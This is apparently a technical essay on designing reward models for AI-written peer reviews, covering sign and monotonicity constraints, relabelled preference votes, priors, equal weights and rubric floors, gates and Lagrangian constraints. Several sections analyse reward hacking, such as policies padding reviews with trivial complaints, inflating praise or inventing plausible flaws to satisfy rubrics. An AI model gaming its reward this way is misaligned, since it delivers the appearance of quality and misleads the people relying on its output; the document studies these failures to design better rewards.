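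The other weights change too. Take criticism and overlap with the manuscript, which had weights of −0.20 and 1.21 in the plain logistic regression on the peer-review votes. Suppose that the two features vary equally and have a correlation of ρ. Ignoring the other seven features and treating the loss as quadratic, the loss above its minimum is

(w₁ + 0.20)² + (w₂ − 1.21)² + 2ρ(w₁ + 0.20)(w₂ − 1.21),

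where w₁ is the weight on criticism and w₂ the weight on overlap. Setting w₁ to zero leaves a function of w₂ alone, which is smallest at

w₂ = 1.21 − 0.20ρ.

The constraint then adds 0.04(1 − ρ²) to the loss. The table gives results for several correlations, and for a stricter rule that criticism's weight must be at least 0.20.

| Correlation ρ | Overlap weight if criticism ≥ 0 | Added loss | Overlap weight if criticism ≥ 0.20 | Added loss |
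| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 1.31 | 0.03 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.21 | 0.04 | 1.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

When the features are correlated, part of the penalty on criticism shifts to overlap. A review with one more unit of criticism typically has ρ more units of overlap, and each of those units is now worth 0.20ρ less, so the review's score falls by 0.20ρ². At a correlation of 0.8 this is 0.13, nearly two-thirds of the original penalty. Critical reviews therefore still score lower than they would have if the designer had set the weight on criticism to zero and left the other weights unchanged.

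This happens because a fit with one binding constraint is identical to a fit that leaves the feature out. Franses and Heij rejected leaving the feature out as a remedy for wrong signs. A designer can avoid the transfer by fitting without a constraint and then changing −0.20 to zero by hand, which leaves overlap at 1.21 but fits the votes slightly worse.

If criticism has zero weight, two reviews that differ only in how much they criticise receive the same reward. Training then gives a model no incentive to delete critical sentences or to add them, so criticism can still decline, as it did in REMOR-H's reviews.

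If the raters like criticism or don't care about it, zero is a better estimate than −0.20, and the constraint has corrected a sampling error. If they dislike criticism, the constraint has moved the estimate away from what they want. The constrained weight is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show which one holds. A positive weight from a constrained fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because indifferent raters would produce one in half of all samples and a weight of zero in the other half. With the standard error of 1.17 estimated earlier for the peer-review votes, the average weight across those samples would be about 0.47.

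### A lower bound above zero

If a guideline calls criticism essential, a weight of zero on criticism seems too low. The designer could require the weight to be at least some positive number, but when that constraint binds, the fitted weight equals the minimum, so the designer has in effect chosen the weight. In the quadratic example, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.20 quadruples the added loss.

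Reviewing guidelines may ask reviewers to identify flaws, but they do not state how many suggestions one identified flaw is worth. Travel modelling offers a partial precedent, because modellers sometimes "assert" a coefficient instead of estimating it, for instance when predicting the use of a railway that has not been built. Bhagat-Conway's *Asserting coefficients and parameter scaling* quotes US Federal Transit Administration guidance that the coefficient on in-vehicle time for journeys between home and work typically lies between −0.03 and −0.02. Under that guidance, an estimate outside the range calls for "some further analysis" and is not automatically replaced.

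Nobody has a comparable range for criticism in peer reviews. A designer could estimate one by having experts apply the guideline to pairs of reviews and fitting weights to their choices. But copying the resulting number into another fit would be risky, because the size of every weight in a Bradley-Terry model depends on how consistent the raters are. If one group's choices are noisier than another's, so that all the log-odds are half as large, all its weights are half as large too. A ratio is safer because it doesn't change when all the weights shrink by the same factor. For example, the designer could require criticism's weight to be at least half the weight on suggestions.

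### Constraints on nonlinear rewards

A nonlinear reward has no single weight for a trait, because the effect of more criticism can depend on how much there already is and on everything else in the review. The counterpart of a sign constraint is a monotonicity constraint: raising the trait, all else equal, must never lower the score. If z is the trait and x stands for all the other features, the reward f must satisfy

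f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

For a smooth function, this means the slope with respect to z is never negative. A flat function meets this condition, so the constraint again rules out punishment without requiring a reward.

Statisticians have long used such constraints to stop models from fitting noise. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, proposed using them to enforce ethical rules such as "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". They call the approach deontological because it restricts how a model may treat each individual, whereas most definitions of fairness in machine learning compare average outcomes between groups.

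In their main example, Wang and Gupta predict whether law students will pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and their score on the law school admission test. They imagine a school using the predictions to decide on admissions or scholarships. An ordinary neural network trained on 19,064 students sometimes penalised better grades. Among applicants with a test score of 15, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Wang and Gupta then trained a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature, and constrained both curves so that they never fall. It classified 94.97% of test cases correctly, compared with 94.89% for the same kind of model without the constraints.

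The test set was a fifth of 27,234 students, so the difference amounts to about four people. The constraints did no visible harm, but the difference is far too small to show that they helped. In a second experiment, on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, Wang and Gupta required that paying a bill earlier never raise the predicted risk of default. With 24 features and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attributed this to chance because training accuracy barely changed. But the drop means about 70 more errors among 6,000 test customers, and chance in the test sample could plausibly explain that only if the two models gave different predictions for more than a fifth of those customers.

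Wang and Gupta warn that accuracy may fall when the training and test data are biased. In an invented example, a model learns to score job applicants from past ratings that discriminate against older people, so it penalises long experience. A constraint removes the penalty but makes the model worse at predicting the biased ratings. Likewise, if raters wrongly vote against sound criticism, a reward model that corrects for this must predict their votes less accurately, both old and new. Whether accuracy falls or stays the same therefore doesn't show whether the constraint was justified.

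### What "all else equal" leaves out

A monotonicity constraint applies to outputs that differ in only one feature. Real outputs differ in many, so critical reviews can still score lower on average. If, for example, criticism adds 0.1 to any review's score and politeness adds 1, critical reviews will score lower on average when they are polite much less often than other reviews.

| | Critical reviews | Gentle reviews |
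| --- | --- | --- |
| Score if polite | 1.1 (20% of reviews) | 1.0 (80% of reviews) |
| Score if rude | 0.1 (80% of reviews) | 0.0 (20% of reviews) |
| Average score | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Criticism raises the score of both polite and rude reviews, yet gentle reviews have the higher average because more of them are polite. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Wang and Gupta proved a limit on the reversal. If no score is negative, the average for gentle reviews is at most a certain multiple of the average for critical ones. To get that multiple, each combination of the other features has its share among gentle reviews divided by its share among critical reviews, and the largest result is the limit. Here it is four, since 80% of gentle reviews are polite and 20% of critical ones are. With many features, some combination will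 usually occur almost entirely among gentle reviews, which makes the limit too high to rule out much.

The paradox may be harmless if the designer wants to discourage rudeness, because rude critical reviews should then score lower. It becomes a problem when the correlated feature is a stand-in for the constrained trait. For example, a reward that is not allowed to penalise criticism could still penalise the word "however". Wang and Gupta note that their method is fully effective only if designers identify and constrain all the relevant features.

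Adding a critical sentence to a review can lower the peer-review reward even when criticism has a positive weight. The reward uses each category's share of sentences, and the other seven shares don't stay fixed, because the new sentence dilutes them. The shares of all eight categories add up to the average number of categories per sentence, which is about 1.6 for human reviews. If every category has a weight of 1 and overlap is ignored, adding one purely critical sentence to a 15-sentence review with that average lowers the total from 24/15 = 1.60 to 25/16 = 1.56. Counting critical sentences instead would avoid this but would reward longer reviews.

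### The precedent of travel costs

Models of travel choice have the same logistic form as Bradley-Terry. They predict, for example, whether people will drive or take the train from the cost and duration of each option. Economic theory holds that raising an option's price, all else equal, should not make people more likely to choose it. Analysts build this into linear models by constraining the signs of coefficients, as *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) explains. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), for instance, lets the cost coefficient vary from person to person, but only over negative values. *RUMBoost* (2024) constrains the effects of cost, travel time and distance to the same direction in models built from decision trees.

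Other analysts respond to a wrong sign by changing the model. In *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020), five models implied that people preferred more expensive public transport. Replacing the cost with its logarithm fixed two of them, and the researchers discarded the other three. The fit has no formal constraint, but the analyst has still used the expected sign to decide which results to keep. Kennedy warned against reworking a model in this way, and *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) calls the practice "sign hacking".

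Neural networks make a wrong sign harder to notice. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, point out that an analyst can easily spot a positive cost coefficient in a linear model, but a network has no such coefficient to check. They added a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction. With small samples, the penalty increased the share of predictions that respond to cost in the expected direction by about 20 percentage points and improved the fit to new data. The gain was smaller with large samples. A constraint that is true of the people making the choices helps most when there are few data to establish it. This would be an argument for constraining a fit to 130 votes if designers knew what the students wanted.

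In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023) enforced the expected directions with artificial data. They generated pairs of trips, which needed no votes, that were identical except that one cost more or took longer. They then penalised the network whenever it gave the worse trip a higher probability. On a Swiss survey of choices between train, car and a proposed high-speed system, the unconstrained network implied that travellers would pay to make their journey longer in 25% to 31% of cases. The penalty reduced this to nearly zero. Test accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.1%, and from 69.4% to 67.8% for a second type of network, but the constrained networks predicted each option's overall share of trips somewhat better than the unconstrained ones.

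In *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models* (2005), Hess, Bierlaire and Polak objected to forcing the sign. When a model suggests that some people like longer journeys, the cause may be something the model omits. People may work on the train, or walk to the office through a park because the shorter route is unpleasant. With a distribution that allows only negative values, the analyst loses the warning that something is missing, and the model fits less well. Hess and his colleagues made the same point about cost in *Discrete mixtures of GEV models* (2005).

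They do not accept every positive estimate either. A normal distribution includes both positive and negative values, so using it to describe how tastes vary can suggest that some people enjoy delays when nobody does. They recommend distributions with bounds estimated from the data, which allow both signs but do not require them. If the coefficient still has the wrong sign after every attempt to improve the model, analysts should stop calling it the effect of travel time, since it evidently includes something else.

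A sign constraint can hide the reason a feature's weight would otherwise be negative. A theorem in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design* (2026) covers outcomes that require two conditions, where a feature makes one condition more likely and the other less likely. If the second effect is strong enough, an ordinary logistic regression gives the feature a negative coefficient despite its positive effect on the first condition. Something similar could happen with reviews if raters liked criticism whenever they read a review to the end, but critical reviews were so dense that few raters finished them. A negative weight in an unconstrained fit might lead the designer to ask why, but a constrained fit would set the weight to zero, and the designer might never find out that the raters had stopped reading.

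The travel precedent supports sign constraints only for designers who believe that a negative weight is a statistical artefact. Analysts who force the cost coefficient to be negative are claiming that hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same trip, and the constraint is meant to bring the estimate closer to what travellers want. A reviewing guideline sets out what a reviewer should do, which may differ from what raters want, and a rater who dislikes criticism is not mistaken about their own taste. The precedent therefore does not support designers who accept that raters dislike criticism and want to overrule them. Both groups should first fit the model without constraints and publish the result, as Taechoyotin and Acuna did, so that the warning is not lost.

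### Relabelling votes

Wang and Gupta's method requires the trait to be an input to the model, but a neural reward model takes only text as input. A designer can instead reverse the labels on selected pairs, so that the response the rater rejected becomes the chosen one.

A simple case shows how this corresponds to changing a weight. Suppose that exactly one response in each of 1,000 pairs has a certain trait, and that it wins 350 times. The fitted weight is the log-odds, ln(350/650) = −0.62. Reversing 150 of the losses makes the score 500 to 500 and the weight zero, which is what a sign constraint would give. Reversing 300 makes the weight +0.62. In general, the number of labels to reverse is

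N × [σ(target weight) − σ(current weight)],

where N is the number of pairs. The designer has to choose a target here too, though it is easy to overlook that choice when it takes the form of a number of labels. Reversing every loss would set no finite target at all, since a trait that always wins has an unlimited weight. Deleting pairs is milder: it takes 300 deleted losses to reach zero, twice the number of reversals.

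Movva and colleagues relabelled some of the Chatbot Arena votes to counter the voters' penalty on refusals of toxic requests. They ranked the pairs by the magnitude of the refusal feature in their sparse autoencoder, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs, and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the best response highest.

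The reward model trained on the original votes was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised this to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper's abstract gives as 37%. Scores on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The two Arena releases that the researchers used contained roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small number of well-chosen reversals had a large effect. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers tested only the reward model and did not train a policy on it.

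The same reversals changed which models appeared to be best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena's Elo ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Relabelling offers a weaker guarantee than a monotonicity constraint. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, adding a comparison with a very small weight never lowers the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The result holds for a broad class of methods that includes Bradley-Terry models and direct preference optimization. It does not cover other pairs, so a reward model that learns to prefer a refusal in one pair may not prefer one in the next. It also does not ensure that the preferred response's own score rises, and that score sometimes fell when they trained six Llama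 models with direct preference optimization. This hardly matters for a reward model, because only the gaps between scores count. In direct preference optimization, however, the scores come from the policy's own probabilities, so both responses can become less likely while a third becomes more likely.

Reversing a label also affects what the reward model learns about every other difference between the two responses. If refusals are shorter than the answers they replace, the reward model receives 1,000 more examples in which the shorter response is preferred. Movva and colleagues' other benchmark scores suggest that such side effects were small in their experiment. Their case was also unusually clear, because each pair they targeted had one unsafe response and one safe response.

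Comparisons between peer reviews would rarely be so clear. A critical review may have lost because its complaints were wrong, so experts would have to confirm the criticism in each pair before the designer reversed the vote. Even then, the gentler review might have been better in other respects.

Artificial pairs like those of Haj Yahia and colleagues would be cleaner. The designer takes a review containing a criticism that experts have confirmed, deletes the criticism, and keeps both versions. A penalty that applies only when the shorter version scores higher is zero once the scores are equal, so, like a sign constraint, it permits indifference between the two versions. If the designer instead adds the pair to the training data with the complete review labelled as preferred, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as that review's score rises further above the other's, and the reward model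 learns to favour the criticism.

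## Priors and equal weights

A sign constraint holds no matter how many votes contradict it. A designer who expects raters to value criticism, but could be persuaded otherwise, can use a prior instead. A prior is a belief about a weight, stated before seeing the votes, that the votes can revise. For example, the designer might believe the weight on criticism is probably near 0.5 and unlikely to be below 0 or above 1.

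### Combining a prior with votes

Suppose the prior is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the fit to the votes gives a weight w with standard error e. The updated estimate is an average of m and w. Each counts in proportion to its precision, which is one over the square of its standard deviation or standard error:

estimate = (m/s² + w/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

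A prior with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a precision of 16. A fitted weight of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.35 has a precision of about 8.2. Weighting each mean by its precision gives an estimate of (8 − 1.6) / 24.2 = 0.26, so the prior makes the negative weight positive. If ten times as many votes gave the same fitted weight, the standard error would fall to 0.11 and the estimate to −0.09.

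| Votes | Standard error | Fitted weight | With the prior | With a sign constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1,300 | 0.11 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 13,000 | 0.035 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0 |

A prior about what raters value therefore reduces the effect of noise in a small sample, but enough data showing a real dislike will override it. In this example, the estimate turns negative at about 640 votes. The constraint applies regardless of how many votes are collected.

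A standard error of 0.35 from 130 votes would require the reviews in a typical pair to differ by 0.5 in their share of critical sentences. The reviews in the students' pairs probably differed much less. With the standard error of 1.17 estimated earlier, the estimate would be 0.47, and the designer would in effect be training on the prior.

In a larger model, the designer can apply this prior by adding a penalty of 8(w − 0.5)² to the total loss. Each vote adds to the loss while the penalty stays the same size, so more votes outweigh it. Ridge regression, a standard method, uses this kind of penalty with a prior mean of zero. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2020) objects that zero is usually not a sensible guess, and constructs non-zero priors from simple rules that people use to make decisions.

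Some priors act as constraints. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, express the known signs of weights as a bell curve cut off at zero. Negative weights have no probability under this prior, so no number of votes can produce one. *VRM* (2026), a reward model that infers how much each of several objectives counts in a judgment, uses a Dirichlet prior, which allows only non-negative weights that add up to one, whatever the data.

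The prior mean in the calculation above is a belief about raters, so it should be based on evidence about raters, such as votes from earlier datasets. In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, Reddit users voted for a critical stance and Community Alignment's annotators voted against it, which would suggest a mean near zero and a wide spread. A designer who instead takes a mean of 0.5 from a reviewing guideline is overriding the raters, though the override weakens as votes accumulate.

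### Allowing for rater bias

A prior about raters is no help to a designer who thinks that raters mark down good criticism by mistake, because more votes only measure the mistake more precisely. That designer needs a model with two unknowns:

observed weight = true weight + rater bias.

The true weight is the one that would fit the raters' choices if they applied the intended standard correctly. Suppose the designer's prior for this weight has a mean of 0.5, the prior for the bias has a mean of −0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose also that there are enough votes to establish that the observed weight is exactly −0.20.

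The designer expected the true weight and the bias to add up to zero, so the observed weight is 0.20 lower than expected. The two priors are equally uncertain, so each estimate falls by half of the difference, to 0.4 for the true weight and −0.6 for the bias. The standard deviation of the true weight falls from 0.25 to 0.18, and more votes of the same kind cannot reduce it further.

The votes depend only on the sum of the true weight and the bias. A true weight of 0.4 with a bias of −0.6 predicts them exactly as well as a true weight of −0.2 with no bias, or a true weight of 3 with a bias of −3.2. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, because even unlimited data would not separate the two quantities. The estimate of the true weight therefore depends on the assumed bias. Each row of this table uses the same votes and the same prior for the true weight.

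| Assumed rater bias | Estimated true weight |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly 0 | −0.20 |
| +0.5, standard deviation 0.25 | −0.10 |
| 0, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.15 |
| −0.5, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.40 |
| −1.0, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.65 |

A positive bias is also possible, for instance if graduate students think harsh reviews look clever. Under the original assumptions, the estimate of the true weight becomes negative only if the observed weight falls below −1. A designer who uses this model should publish that threshold so that readers can see how much the raters could dislike criticism without changing the designer's mind.

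Only outside evidence, such as votes from experts who have time to check the papers, can fix the bias. If the experts' votes on the same pairs give criticism a weight of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2, the estimate of the true weight falls from 0.40 to 0.27. More expert votes would narrow it further. This assumes that the experts are unbiased. They must also be as consistent as the raters, because inconsistency shrinks every weight in a fit.

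Outcomes can reveal a bias that experts share. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival. The doctors had recorded useful information but combined it badly, and collecting more of their overall ratings would never have revealed this. A similar test of peer review would check whether the flaws reviewers identified later led to a correction or a failed replication. That would take years, and most papers never get such a test.

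Changing the instructions is quicker but less informative. If criticism gets a weight of −0.20 from raters who choose the review they prefer and +0.30 from raters who apply a guideline, the change in instructions has shifted the weight by 0.50. That shift measures the difference in bias between the two groups, and the designer can infer one group's bias from it only by assuming that the other group has none. The sycophancy studies described earlier can help set a plausible range for the bias, but they involved different raters judging different traits.

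### Equal weights as predictors

A designer who cannot estimate the weights reliably could give every feature the same weight, as Taechoyotin and Acuna did for REMOR-U. Psychologists have studied equal weighting for decades. Dawes calls a linear model "improper" if its weights are set by anything other than a best fit to the outcome, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes for different methods in five comparisons.

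| Outcome | Judges | Model of the judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that a formula gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | not reported |

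The model of the judges is a regression fitted to the judges' own predictions, so it is the closest counterpart to a reward fitted to raters' votes. Equal weights predicted outcomes better than this model in every comparison. Random weights with the right signs did about as well as the judges' weights, so the sizes of the judges' weights added little. These results are the best evidence for replacing fitted weights with equal ones when the aim is to track an outcome that raters judge poorly, but they are not evidence that equal weights would predict the raters' own votes.

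Equal weights do well because moderate errors in the size of a weight barely change a ranking. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Errors in sign change the ranking more. With nine uncorrelated features that matter equally, the correlation with the correct score is 0.96 after doubling one weight, 0.94 after dropping that feature, and 0.78 after reversing its sign.

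Small samples favour equal weights because fitted weights also pick up noise. According to Dawes, a regression needs 15 to 20 observations per feature before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. Equal weights predicted grades better with nine students per feature, while regression was clearly better on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per feature. The peer-review fits had about 12 votes per feature, and a vote for one of two reviews contains less information than a grade.

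Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, went further and argued that equal weights lose little even when the correct weights are known. The theorem behind this claim applies to k uncorrelated features, scaled to equal variance, whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer calculated that replacing them all with 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the outcome's variance. The correct figure is k/48, because a uniform distribution of width 0.5 has a variance of 0.5²/12, or 1/48.

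Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, pointed out the more serious problem that the theorem's conditions are impossible with more than three features. For uncorrelated, standardised features, the squared weights add up to the share of variance explained, which cannot exceed 1. Weights spread between 0.25 and 0.75 have an average square above 0.25, so the squares of four or more would add up to more than 1. With three features, equal weights would lose about 6 percentage points of the 81% of variance that the correct weights explain.

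Rozeboom also showed when equal weights fail. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the squared correlation between the equally weighted score and the correct one is 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the correct weights divided by their mean. If one of nine weights is ten times as large as each of the others, the correlation is only 0.58. But rounding weights to a few values such as 1, 2, 3 and 4 still almost never matters when features are numerous and reasonably similar.

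Parpart and colleagues tested a range of compromises between regression and equal weights on 20 datasets, using pairwise comparisons such as which of two houses sold for more. When both methods knew the correct signs, regression generally beat equal weights, which suggests that much of the usual advantage of equal weights comes from getting the signs right. A prior of intermediate strength gave the best results on every dataset. *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019) similarly uses a penalty that pulls weights towards one another. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) traces this idea to early work on psychological tests. With known signs, Lichtenberg and Şimşek's method beat two standard alternatives on 5 of 13 datasets and roughly matched them on the rest. In simulations where the signs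 were unknown, it still did well, while a method that forced every weight to be non-negative did considerably worse than methods without that rule.

The peer-review reward meets few of the conditions for equal weights:

- Equal weights make sense only for standardised features, as Dawes notes, but REMOR-U's reward added up raw values. Overlap with the manuscript supplied less than 1% of its average reward, so its weight was equal only in name.
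- Wainer requires features that are positively correlated with one another, and critical reviews may well contain less praise. If two features have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation of 0.80 in the earlier example falls to 0.50.
- Wainer also advises leaving out any feature whose direction is unknown, and investigating negative weights that persist. The direction of criticism is exactly what the raters and the guideline disagree about.

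A designer can reply that the target is good reviewing rather than votes, and that the guideline determines the sign of the weights. Dawes would accept this argument, and recommends equal weights for goals that nobody can measure yet, such as a student's eventual professional fulfilment. But the evidence that equal weights work comes from cases where researchers could measure the outcome.

### Equal weights in a reward

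These comparisons mostly concern scoring things that already exist. A university that ranks applicants with slightly wrong weights will still admit mostly the same people. Dawes also reports how the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its ability to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders, so two researchers weighted the three equally. The chosen bullet was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use. But for all but eight of the available bullets, there was another that was at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. Any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight, which limited the harm that bad weights could do.

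A language model in training has no such list. It can write new reviews, and it will tend to change whichever features raise the reward most easily. Suppose that each sentence of criticism adds 1 to a review's real value and each sentence of praise adds 0.3, and that a model can add two sentences of praise as easily as one of criticism. The criticism would add 1 to the real value and the praise 0.6. Equal weights would raise the reward by 1 for the criticism and 2 for the praise, so training would favour the worse addition. Yet if the two features are uncorrelated and vary equally across existing reviews, the equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.88 with their real value, so a designer who tested it only as a predictor would think it was good.

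Something like this may explain why praise rose so much more than criticism in REMOR-U's reviews. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to shift weight during training towards the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing, while preserving the designer's priorities.

Training can also push features far outside the range in which anyone has tested the weights. Linear models work well when a higher value on each feature predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the other features. That may hold for praise when it makes up 13% of a review's sentences, as in the human reviews, but it is doubtful at 61%, as in REMOR-U's reviews.

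Tetris gives some evidence for equal weights under optimisation. Lichtenberg and Şimşek trained a program that scores every placement of a piece with a weighted sum of eight features, such as the number of holes, and plays the one with the highest score. They took the signs of the weights from an existing Tetris program. With the penalty that pulls weights together, the program cleared more than 1,000 lines per game on average after training on three decisions, and it learned faster than with the alternatives. *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that a program that learned the signs through play soon did nearly as well as one that was given them at the start.

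But Tetris programs choose among at most 34 placements, count holes exactly, and learn from the number of lines they clear. A model that writes reviews can choose almost any text, its features come from fallible classifiers, and its reward includes no independent measure of the review's quality.

Despite these differences, equal or hand-set weights are common in rewards based on rubrics (lists of written criteria). *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding or averaging scores across criteria as the default method. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that with such sums, a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

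## Rubric floors and gates, and how models game them

A designer who does not want easier merits to make up for missing criticism can require it, and there are four common ways to write the requirement:

- A bonus adds reward for each unit of the trait.
- A floor sets a minimum level and deducts reward from outputs below it, but pays nothing extra above it.
- A gate withholds the reward for all other merits until an output meets the requirement.
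- A constraint in the training objective sets a minimum for the policy's average output, and training works out how much reward the trait must earn to reach it.

### Three reviews under each rule

This example uses three invented reviews of the same flawed paper. The gentle review contains no criticism. The sound review makes two correct, important criticisms. The padded review makes six trivial complaints about typos and figure colours. A reward fitted to raters' votes gives the gentle review 1.0, the padded review 0.8 and the sound review 0.6, because these raters mind trivial complaints less than serious ones.

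| Rule | Gentle (0 points) | Sound (2 points) | Padded (6 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted reward alone | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per critical point | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Floor of two points, minus 0.1 for each one missing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Floor of two points, minus 0.3 for each one missing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gate: at least one critical point | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gate: at least one correct and important point | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

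The gentle review still scores higher than the sound one under the bonus and the lenient floor, because it starts 0.4 ahead and neither rule closes that gap. A stricter floor or a gate puts the gentle review last.

The padded review ranks first, or ties for first, under every rule that only counts critical points. Raising the bonus increases its advantage, because the bonus applies six times to the padded review and only twice to the sound one. A floor or a gate adds no reward for the extra complaints, but the padded review easily meets the minimum, and the raters' preference for it then determines the ranking.

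Only the last rule ranks the sound review first, and it needs a judge who can tell whether a criticism is correct and important. When a paper has no important flaws, the rule gives an accurate review nothing but may reward one that invents a plausible flaw. The designer therefore needs an exception for such papers and a way to recognise them.

### Constraints in the training objective

A constraint works differently because it applies to the policy as a whole. The designer might ask training to maximise the usual objective on the condition that reviews contain at least two critical points on average. The standard method adds a term for the condition:

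average reward + λ × (average number of critical points − 2) − β × KL.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, here the reward given per critical point. Training raises λ when the policy falls short of the minimum and lowers it, but never below zero, when the policy exceeds it. λ settles at the smallest value that meets the requirement. The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived is the same kind of multiplier.

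Suppose the starting model writes gentle reviews 60% of the time, sound ones 30% and padded ones 10%, and that β is 0.5. The idealised policy then changes as follows.

| Training | λ | Gentle | Sound | Padded | Critical points per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Fitted reward alone | 0 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 0.8 |
| At least two critical points on average | 0.12 | 53% | 20% | 27% | 2.0 |
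| At least one correct and important point on average | 0.40 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 1.3 |

When the constraint counts all critical points, the policy meets the target mainly by writing more padded reviews. Over half its reviews still contain no criticism, because one padded review with six points makes up for two gentle ones with none. Counting only correct and important points works much better, but adding one such point reduces the fitted reward by more than three times as much as adding a critical point of any kind. The size of this reduction measures how strongly the fitted reward conflicts with the guideline.

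*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea directly to preference data. The method maximises how often people would prefer the policy's outputs on one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping that rate above a set minimum for each of the other objectives. Because the minimums apply to preference rates, a designer could base one on votes from raters who had applied a reviewing guideline.

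They also found that a policy can appear to meet a minimum only because the estimate from a limited dataset is too high. They therefore apply the minimum to a pessimistic estimate, which they get by reweighting the data to make the policy look as bad as possible without moving far from the original distribution. If the minimum is unreachable, the multiplier keeps rising until the required trait outweighs everything else in the reward, whichever estimate is used.

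### Fitting the bonus to a written policy

Choosing the size of a bonus by hand is as arbitrary as choosing a minimum weight for criticism. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI developed to derive the bonus size from a written policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse and in what style. The researchers wanted an alternative to human ratings partly because raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some raters favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

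Mu and colleagues broke the policy into propositions, yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimated the probability that each one was true of a response. These probabilities, along with a few that combined them into grades such as "ideal", became the features φ in

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where R is the score from an ordinary reward model fitted to raters' judgments of helpfulness. There were between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the policy called for a brief refusal, a more sympathetic one or a helpful answer.

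They fitted the weights without any votes. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of different quality. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The policy determined how the four ranked. The loss for each pair was

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one),

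which reaches zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

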